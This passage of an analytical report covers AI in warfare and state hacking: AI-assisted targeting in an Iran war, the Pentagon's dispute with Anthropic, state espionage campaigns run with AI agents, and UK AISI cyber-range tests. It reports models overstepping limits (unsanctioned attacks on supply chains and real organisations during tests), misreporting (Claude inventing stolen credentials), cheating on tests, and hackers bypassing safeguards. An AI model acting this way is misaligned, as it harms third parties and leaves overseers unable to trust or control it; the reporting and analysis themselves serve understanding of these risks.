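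The evidence of superficial review is clearer in Gaza, where Israel used the Lavender system to identify suspected militants. One operator told the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call that he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". His account shows that a military can keep requiring human approval even when the people approving targets give them little scrutiny, though it is not evidence that American officers did the same in Iran.

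Language models could make this problem worse. Kane and Chaudhry warn that fluent recommendations with exact coordinates may encourage officers to defer to them. A summary can also omit important details. If an old report mentions a school and the summary doesn't, an officer who reads only the summary has no reason to stop.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Published death tolls range from 156 to about 175, and most of the dead were children. On 7 March, President Trump blamed Iran without evidence. According to ProPublica, the research group Bellingcat said the next day that it had authenticated a video of an American Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that the United States opened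 a formal investigation that month. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

The best-supported explanation is outdated intelligence. The school had shared a compound with a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard until 2016, and American databases still listed the site as military. Officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's unnamed sources blame the people who built the target list for missing new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military also missed a note identifying the building as a school.

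AI's role is still unclear. Klare writes that, according to a preliminary assessment by Central Command, the site ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. That seems to conflict with Albergotti's account that the site probably came from the list built up over decades. Both could be true if Maven drew on the old list to make a new one. No inquiry has publicly established that Claude summarised, ranked or recommended the site.

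In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had aimed the missile at the school building itself, not at the neighbouring base. It found reasonable grounds to believe that this was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). The finding that the school was the target is consistent with the database error, since staff who believed the building was military would have aimed at it.

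The American military made similar mistakes before it used language models. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) gives examples, including a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. Faster targeting could still increase the number of such mistakes. If one database entry in a hundred were wrong, a campaign against 13,000 targets would hit about 130 wrong sites, even if AI added no errors.

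The same software could also catch some of these errors. Even Iranian business listings mentioned the school, and a language model is well suited to comparing a database entry with such listings, websites and newer images. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg, the military and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, though it cannot correct the official databases. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features.

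### The dispute over permitted uses

While the Pentagon was preparing for the war, it was arguing with Anthropic over the military's use of Claude. The company's contract banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February, two days before the bombing began.

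The Pentagon argued that it had to be able to use its software for any lawful purpose. Amodei replied that frontier models were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Officials said humans were approving the strikes in Iran, so the disagreement was about what the military might do later.

On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Claude a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never before given to an American company. Three days later, the Pentagon, which was still using Claude in the war, ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. President Trump had also told all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

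Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, under different laws, and got opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms. The ruling blocked measures such as telling contractors to end unrelated business with the company (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that a company that openly enforces its own limits is not the kind of danger the law was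 meant to cover.

Anthropic petitioned the appeals court again on 13 October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will probably rehear the case.

### The move to other suppliers

The Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI suppliers approved for its most secret networks from one to eight on 1 May, without waiting for the courts. In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Maven had stopped using Claude "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster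 than both. He was in charge of the change and cited no test results, so his account is weak evidence about which model is better for military work.

Most military staff use language models through GenAI.mil, a separate service for unclassified work. The Pentagon announced it in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, starting with Google's Gemini. It planned to add Claude, but the dispute ended that plan. It added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT is for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. A military with access to a frontier model can still get much less from it than a private customer does. One official told Vincent that Claude at home took 20 minutes to do work that took four hours on government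 systems, where the official could not build agents.

### Dependence on one supplier

Michael said relying on a single model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because the model might have fallen behind its rivals. Replacing it was slow because connecting a new model to classified systems takes a lot of work. A delay of several months, which is inconvenient in a war against Iran, could last longer than the decisive phase of a war against China.

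A military could lose the use of a model through a contract dispute, but also because a hacker steals or tampers with it or staff discover a serious flaw. If every headquarters uses the same model, an enemy who learns how to make it produce errors can do so at all of them. No supplier can take away the PLA's open-weight models, but American researchers can download them and look for flaws.

Using several suppliers reduces these risks but creates more work, because each model fails in different ways and staff have to learn when to trust it. Kane and Chaudhry note that the Pentagon did not expand its testing staff to match the longer list of suppliers, although its January strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. The military also still depends on Palantir's software, and switching from Claude to ChatGPT does not help if that software fails. In March, the Pentagon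 decided to make Maven a permanent programme, and its 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system.

### What the war can show about a peer war

Iran could not contest American air operations or networks as China could, so American drones and satellites could keep sending images and staff could keep using distant computers. The Iran campaign therefore tested Maven under fairly favourable conditions. Maven would probably be slower and less accurate in a war against China.

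Image recognition is already less accurate in poor conditions. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. The software may have improved since Bloomberg published these figures in 2024, but a peer would also use camouflage and decoys. A Ukrainian drone developer said automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. A language model might flag detections that are inconsistent with each other, or it might generate a convincing explanation based on false detections.

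Maven has also been used in Ukraine, where Russian jamming makes conditions closer to those of a peer war. The American general Christopher Donahue called the war there Maven's "laboratory". But the United States gave Ukraine a version without its most advanced features or precise targeting data, so its use there is weak evidence of how the full system would perform in a peer war.

The Iran war also shows that hitting targets quickly does not guarantee victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November, Iran was still striking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers were passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Against China, the United States would be more likely to run out of missiles than targets. Choosing the best use for each missile would then matter more than producing a long target list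 quickly. The public record of the Iran war contains almost no evidence on how well Claude could help with that choice.

Smaller staffs could help more against China than they did against Iran. A targeting cell of 20 people is easier to hide and move than one of 2,000, but it still needs a connection to the computers that run its software.

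## Recorded cases of state hackers using models

Chinese hackers were using Claude to spy on governments and companies five months before American staff used it in the war against Iran. Anthropic found out because customers' requests to Claude pass through systems the company can monitor. Reports from companies that run closed models are therefore some of the most direct public evidence of how state hackers use AI. But these companies choose which cases to publish, and outsiders can rarely check the details.

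### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that the hackers broke into "a handful" of them.

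The hackers chose the targets. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, then looked for weaknesses, worked out how to exploit them, moved through the networks it had entered and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Several copies worked on different targets at once. The hackers themselves decided when to move from searching to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to go further into a network, and what to take. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours to find and use a flaw, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours on a database and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes.

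Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check all its results, which used up some of the time it saved. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully automatic attacks.

### Doubts about the evidence

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, notes that some researchers urged caution because there had been little independent validation. Anthropic published little to help them. It did not name the victims or explain why it blamed the Chinese state, and its report contains no technical traces, such as the addresses of the hackers' servers, that other security teams could compare with their own records. Anthropic did share more information with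 the authorities and some of the affected organisations.

The estimate of Claude's autonomy is hard to interpret even if the facts are right. Anthropic based it on the pace of the work, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, and took the pace as proof that the model was working autonomously. At its peak the campaign involved several operations a second, which is far too fast for a person typing but not for an ordinary script. The hackers also relied mostly on existing open-source security tools, which may have done some of the work that Anthropic attributes to Claude.

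A percentage of the work also doesn't measure how much each task matters. In Anthropic's two examples, people contributed about 1% to 14% of the working time, but in those few minutes they decided whether to break in and what to steal. The campaign is fairly good evidence that a model could do much of a hacking team's routine work in late 2025, but much weaker evidence that the model could have managed without the team.

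Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude, but argued that other frontier models probably behave similarly. It defended releasing such models by saying that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". That may be true, but the company sells Claude to defenders, and a dramatic account of AI hacking gives them a reason to buy it. In October 2025, a month before Anthropic's account, OpenAI said it had seen no evidence that its models were giving attackers new offensive capabilities (IT Brew, 2025). The two accounts are compatible, because GTG-1002 used mostly old tools and Claude mainly reduced the labour needed to use them.

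### Spying on Ukraine and its drone suppliers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It is easier to check than the report on GTG-1002 because it includes technical traces for several cases. Microsoft had separately described one group's methods in July.

That group, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006, was spying on Ukraine and its supporters. Anthropic considers its methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage, and public reporting links it to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. It targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and arms companies. AI agents researched targets, ran much of the group's phishing campaign and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They also repaired the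 group's malware when security products began to detect it. Detection normally slows attackers and costs them money because people have to rebuild the tools. If agents can rebuild them quickly, defenders gain less from each detection.

The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days analysing the kit and learned the product's design, parts and suppliers. A country at war could use such information to copy a drone, look for weaknesses in it or find the factories that make its parts. Unlike the GTG-1002 campaign, this espionage took place during a war, though Ukraine is not Russia's peer.

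People still made each targeting decision, but some jobs, such as collecting files from victims' cloud storage, ran on a schedule with nobody involved. More autonomy did not always mean more harm. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it studied.

### Students and automatic attacks

Anthropic traced another operation, GTG-10007, to Chinese-speaking hackers who probably lived in Changsha. Two were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a Chinese security company. The group targeted about 50 organisations and took citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also had AI agents search security products for flaws around the clock, and in one month they found more than a dozen possible flaws unknown to the manufacturers. Thirteen other agents collected public material on a schedule, including from American military and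 government websites.

Anthropic calls this espionage and says the collection matched a state's priorities, but does not name a state sponsor. The hackers may have worked for the government or hoped to sell it what they found. Anthropic argues that the sophistication of an attack no longer shows who is behind it. That could be dangerous in a crisis between China and the United States. American investigators who found an advanced intrusion in a port's network could not assume that Beijing had ordered it, and Beijing could more easily deny an intrusion that it had ordered.

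In November 2026, Google reported what it believes was the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish without human involvement. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the attackers targeted French media, entertainment and education websites, and that Google did not name a group or a state. Google's earlier reports had mostly described AI speeding up work that people still directed. The attack suggests that attackers no longer always need the human approvals used in the GTG-1002 campaign, at least against civilian websites. Military networks may be much harder to attack, and most public evidence of how models perform against well-defended networks comes from tests. Google also found a China-linked group building an automated attack system, probably for espionage.

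### Different states, different purposes

Google has reported on hackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The table combines the Anthropic cases with findings from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, and from a later Google report that SecurityWeek summarised in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026).

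| State | Main recorded purposes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| China | Espionage and the search for new flaws | Profiling important targets and writing malware |
| Russia | Spying on Ukraine and its supporters | Stealing drone technology and officials' messages |
| Iran | Researching people and deceiving them | Finding email addresses and translating material for deceptive messages |
| North Korea | Stealing money and the search for new flaws | Supporting cryptocurrency theft and sending thousands of requests to analyse known flaws |

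Most of these purposes are older than the models. Microsoft (2025) described China's hacking in general as "global espionage at scale", Russia's as still focused on Ukraine, and North Korea's as a way to raise revenue. So far AI seems to have made this work easier without changing what each state wants. The examples can't show which state uses AI most, because the companies don't publish comparable totals.

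States also use models to influence opinion. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user had it edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States.

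Influence campaigns that use AI have mostly had modest results. Google Threat Intelligence Group found in May that AI had not given them any breakthrough capability. Anthropic found that most of the content it uncovered attracted little or no real audience, and that campaigns reached the most people when state media distributed their content. One Russian operator used Claude to produce material for daily broadcasts on a radio station in the Central African Republic, where access to the station probably mattered more than any improvement in the writing.

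### What the companies cannot see

A military that runs an open-weight model on its own computers sends no requests to Anthropic or OpenAI, so neither company has any record of what it does. Google has seen some evidence of local models because it also investigates break-ins. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that a China-linked group hosted its own model on cloud systems it had broken into during a campaign against American medical facilities. The hackers in Google's November case used local models alongside frontier ones. But investigators can find such evidence only after someone discovers the break-in, and even then they may not know whether a person or a model did the work.

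According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, Anthropic says that the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. One of those customers, probably affiliated with the PLA, was handling surveillance footage of a person. Anthropic could see this use of a Chinese service only because the developer forwarded the customer's requests to Claude.

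The published cases probably over-represent hackers who were willing to use an American company's service and worked on a large enough scale to attract attention. The PLA's tenders for AI attack tools suggest it also wants systems of its own. In a war, it would have more reason to use them, since an American company could close its accounts or pass its requests to the Pentagon. A fall in reported misuse during a crisis might therefore mean only that Chinese hackers had switched to private models.

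Even for closed models, each company sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes those in its September report as the most notable and novel it had found, and none of the hacking involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Not all of them were linked to states, and a count of banned accounts is little help in estimating how many a company missed.

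### Spying and sabotage

The hacking that Anthropic attributes to states is espionage. A spy copies information and usually wants the target to keep working normally. A wartime saboteur has to make something fail, such as a port's cranes or an air-defence network, often at a particular moment. This requires understanding the specific equipment and keeping access to it until the attack. Rehearsal is also difficult, because a test on the real system could reveal the intrusion.

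Espionage and sabotage can start in the same way. In its annual report on digital threats, Microsoft (2026) notes that states break into critical infrastructure to steal data, to prepare for later attacks and sometimes to cause destruction. Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 had passed lasting access to other teams after collecting the intelligence it wanted. Those teams could in principle have used the access for sabotage, but there is no public evidence that they did. In Anthropic's 2026 cases, the closest anyone came to controlling physical equipment was when criminals who had broken into an energy company claimed they could change the current in customers' home electric-car chargers.

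The weaknesses of AI hackers would also matter differently in a war. Google found that automated attacks leave obvious traces, according to Otto, which is a serious problem for an intruder who must stay hidden for months. In the first hours of a war, an attacker might accept being noticed if the damage came before defenders could respond. But invented results would do more harm in war than in spying. A commander who has timed an air raid for a radar failure that never happens may lose aircraft, while a spy whose stolen password doesn't work can try another the next day.

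Governments have good reason not to sabotage a peer in peacetime, because doing so could start a war. The lack of published cases of such sabotage is therefore weak evidence about what their models could do in a war.

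## Tests of cyber attack on simulated networks

Reports of real intrusions seldom show how much a model could have done without the hackers who used it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studies what models can do alone on simulated networks, where it controls the target, limits how much computing the model can use and can repeat the attack. It made these tests much harder during 2026, and the newest models still passed them.

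### How AISI measures hacking ability

The simplest tests are single tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) used 70 such tasks. People with a technical background but little security experience can usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 are meant for specialists with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, and AISI compared the models' average success rates.

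A real intrusion involves many such tasks in a row, and an early mistake can ruin the rest. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that single puzzles were too simple and unrealistic to test advanced models and gave little evidence of how the models would cope with defensive monitoring. AISI therefore built cyber ranges in which a model has to plan an attack, carry it out over many steps and recover when something fails.

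AISI also uses the single tasks to estimate a "time horizon", the length of task, measured in the hours an expert would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. The model may need far less time. Researchers can use the measure to compare models released years apart, but it stops working once a model can complete even the longest tasks in the collection.

### The Last Ones and the doubling time

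The range called The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network with about 20 machines. AISI built in a 32-step attack route that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later completed it in 2 of 10, according to gentic.news, which also reports that Mythos Preview scored 69% on expert-level single tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. These differences are too small to show which model was better.

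Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes later results, in which Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance alone could explain a rise from three to six. Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

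In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks doubled every 8 months, which is nearly a threefold increase in a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded even the faster trend. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so AISI could no longer measure their horizons well, and it did not know whether these results were a single jump or the start of a new, faster trend.

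### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It imitates the office network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The designers followed many standard defensive practices and did not plant a route for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run. The times and costs in the table come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

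| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated fault in the computing infrastructure. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the five months of human work that some news coverage compared with this time went into building the network, not breaking into it. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

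The two Astra models also formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. This matters in a contest between peers because a well-run military network will usually have fixed the well-known flaws.

AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to give both models its highest cyber rating, "Critical". Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy provides evidence of the second ability but can't establish the first, which concerns real systems.

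### Safeguards, defenders and a set-up error

AISI tested the models without the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with hacking. Those safeguards would stop many users. OpenAI reports that when it tested attempts to bypass them, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the safeguards are a weaker barrier to a state than to a criminal. OpenAI already offers approved security users a less restricted version of GPT-6.2, and an allied government could negotiate similar access. China could not expect such access, so for Beijing the result mostly indicates what China's own models may later be able to do.

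The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation. Zero Energy had automatic security controls, but nobody was watching for intruders or trying to remove them. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted more than 15 hours, long enough for an alert security team to notice something and disconnect the affected machines. The security company Irregular separately tested how well models avoid detection, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives GPT-6 Astra 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra always succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, so hacking ability apparently improved far more than the ability to hide. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, which suggests that Zero Energy's defences are some way below the strongest.

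A set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an intruder would be after getting through the outer defences. The error makes Zero Energy poor evidence about breaking in from outside. It affects the comparison with The Last Ones less, because AISI's earlier ranges also began after the attacker had gained initial access. The starting point is also plausible for a state, since intelligence services try to gain such access long before they need it. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

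Other differences from a real company could make the test easier or harder. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so there was less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a harder range might have revealed more abilities. Models can also exploit quirks of a test that would not exist elsewhere. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

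### How a military network differs

An arms supplier's office network may look a lot like Zero Energy. Russian hackers have already used AI agents to steal from drone makers, and the December result suggests that such theft could soon take much less human work. The networks that control air defences or missiles are less like anything AISI has tested.

Many military systems have no connection to the internet. AISI cut off internet access during its test too, but it had placed the models inside the network. Against an isolated system, an attacker would first need another way in, such as a spy or a compromised supplier. Frontier models rely on trying something, reading the result and trying again. Even after the attacker got in, a model in a distant data centre could not work this way, so it would have to prepare software in advance that could work alone.

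Weapons and power stations also contain specialised machinery. Cooling Tower is the best public evidence on whether models can attack it, but that evidence is limited. In its first attempts in April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network before it reached the industrial equipment. Its later successes show that a model can complete a short attack on a simulated control system. However, makers of industrial equipment publish manuals for much of what they sell, whereas an enemy's radar may be secret and hard to obtain, so a model would have little to study and nothing to practise on.

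Timing would also be a problem. A commander might want an air-defence network to fail just as aircraft cross the border. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took longer than 15.4 hours, so the attack would have to begin at least a day or two early. The model would then have to keep its access hidden until the aircraft arrived, and these models have improved least at hiding. Starting several attacks at once would raise the chance that one finishes in time, but also the chance that someone notices.

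A perfect score in 12 runs doesn't guarantee reliability, because at the usual 95% confidence level it is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%. If an operation needed three separate attacks to work and each had a 78% chance, all three would succeed less than half the time.

The agents may also attack targets that nobody told them to attack. In September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain, meaning the outside code and services that a target depends on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. During one of the institute's own tests, agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests in the summer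 of 2026. In a crisis, a government might order an agent to explore a naval supplier's network and later discover that it had broken into a hospital's. The other side would have little reason to believe this was an accident.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's response

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that reviewed Zero Energy's design, responded on the day AISI published the results. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, by Peter Haigh, argues that the progress of frontier models changes the risks for every organisation. According to extracts in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency warned against reading the results as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", but thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could break into some British company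 networks, especially those that fall short of official security standards. It added that defenders could probably detect such attacks.

The NCSC considers any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. It advised organisations to disconnect whatever does not need the internet, replace old systems they cannot monitor or repair, and install security fixes within hours instead of days. Armed forces may find this harder than companies, because they keep equipment in service for decades and a crew cannot easily restart a radar on watch to install an update.

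### How far open-weight models trail

In a July study, AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On single tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro about as well as one released five months before. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse than a different closed model that was seven months older and had not been the best of its time. AISI concluded that the open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

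AISI put less weight on the ranges because it had fewer of them, but the longer gap may be more relevant for military purposes because an intruder has to complete a whole attack. The study could not determine whether the open models stopped because one step was too hard or because they lost track of a long plan.

In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found in a preliminary assessment that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the leading American closed models in hacking. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking. That lag is at the upper end of AISI's range and longer than the four months Epoch AI estimates for general ability.

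If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, an open model that is four to seven months behind can handle tasks only about 36% to 55% as long. The difference may be larger after a jump such as the one in April. AISI cautioned that its July estimate did not predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so it is unknown how a Chinese model would do there.

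The open models were much cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with the comparable Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A state that wanted to break into thousands of poorly defended networks might prefer the cheapest adequate model to the best one. Criminals and other hackers seem to be making similar choices. In November the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the lower cost of attacks partly to "cheap, capable open models", and found that the attackers had exploited no new weaknesses.

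The NCSC expects open models to match the ability of the Astra models in 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so open models would match it between about March and June if they remain four to seven months behind. Like the rankings of general ability, these estimates leave out unpublished models.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never broke into Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, always did. A lead of half a year can therefore matter in cyber attack, because a small difference between models can decide whether an attack works at all, and software can spread within days. The same lead would hardly matter in most military technology, because a new aircraft or submarine takes many years to enter service.

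A country can also turn a temporary lead into a longer advantage. Weapon designs it steals in those months remain useful after its rival catches up, and some of the access it gains to the rival's networks may last until a war. It can use the same time to find and repair flaws in its own networks. AISI describes the gap as a period in which defenders with the best closed models can prepare before others get the same abilities without safeguards.

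But a military benefits from a new model only once its own staff can use it. The Pentagon needed months to replace Claude on its classified networks, and a similar delay could use up most of a lead of four to seven months. Chinese network defenders can use the same months to disconnect or repair their most exposed systems. They know roughly what the newest American models can do because OpenAI and AISI both published their findings about Astra.

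## Trials of models in cyber defence

Defenders can use the same models as attackers to search their own software for flaws, and the British government has tried this on a small scale. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which nine public bodies used frontier models to scan their own public code. Specialists from AISI and the NCSC worked with them at weekly sessions. The teams found 407 weaknesses, some of which could have let an outsider bypass a login or run software on a government system. They fixed all the critical ones and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

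### How the British teams worked

The organisers gave the teams access to models and let them develop their own methods. One team passed each codebase through six AI agents in turn, each checking the previous agent's work, and a team member then checked every result by hand. In one case, an agent downgraded a flaw after finding that a backup mechanism was in place. Another team began with ordinary scanning software and had models examine its results, look for ways to combine several flaws into one attack, and confirm which flaws were real. Another department turned an audit of hundreds of services into five sets of reusable instructions for Claude.

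The teams spent £13,000 on model use, or about £32 a finding. This excludes staff time, and the departments already knew about some of the weaknesses. The Centre does not say how many were new or describe any comparison with teams working without models, so the trial is better evidence that the method is cheap than that it works better than older methods.

The Centre concluded that many models near the frontier scan code about equally well, and that how a team divides up the work matters more than which model it uses. Agents flagged possible flaws much faster than people could check them, and departments then had to write, review and install a fix for each real flaw. A second phase will include unpublished government code, which is closer to what armed forces use.

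### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began a much larger effort, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. The company gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release publicly, to organisations that maintain widely used software, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

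Anthropic did not say how many repairs the partners made in total. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that companies often fix their own products quietly and that outsiders cannot count those fixes. Epoch AI did find a spike in the flaws that 21 large software organisations disclosed, though better AI may not be the only cause.

Anthropic also searches open-source software for flaws itself and publishes running totals (Anthropic, 2026). By 2 November, its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 (94.2%) to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the projects' maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, 3,225 of them without outside review. Maintainers had repaired 629 of the reported flaws, about one in eight.

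VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports worse results. The security company counted only 217 repairs in Anthropic's public list of individual findings, and 15 new ones since early September, when Anthropic had added 11,813 findings. But Anthropic's overall total of repairs rose by 208 in those two months, and VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, which suggests that the list is incomplete. On either count, far fewer flaws have been repaired than found.

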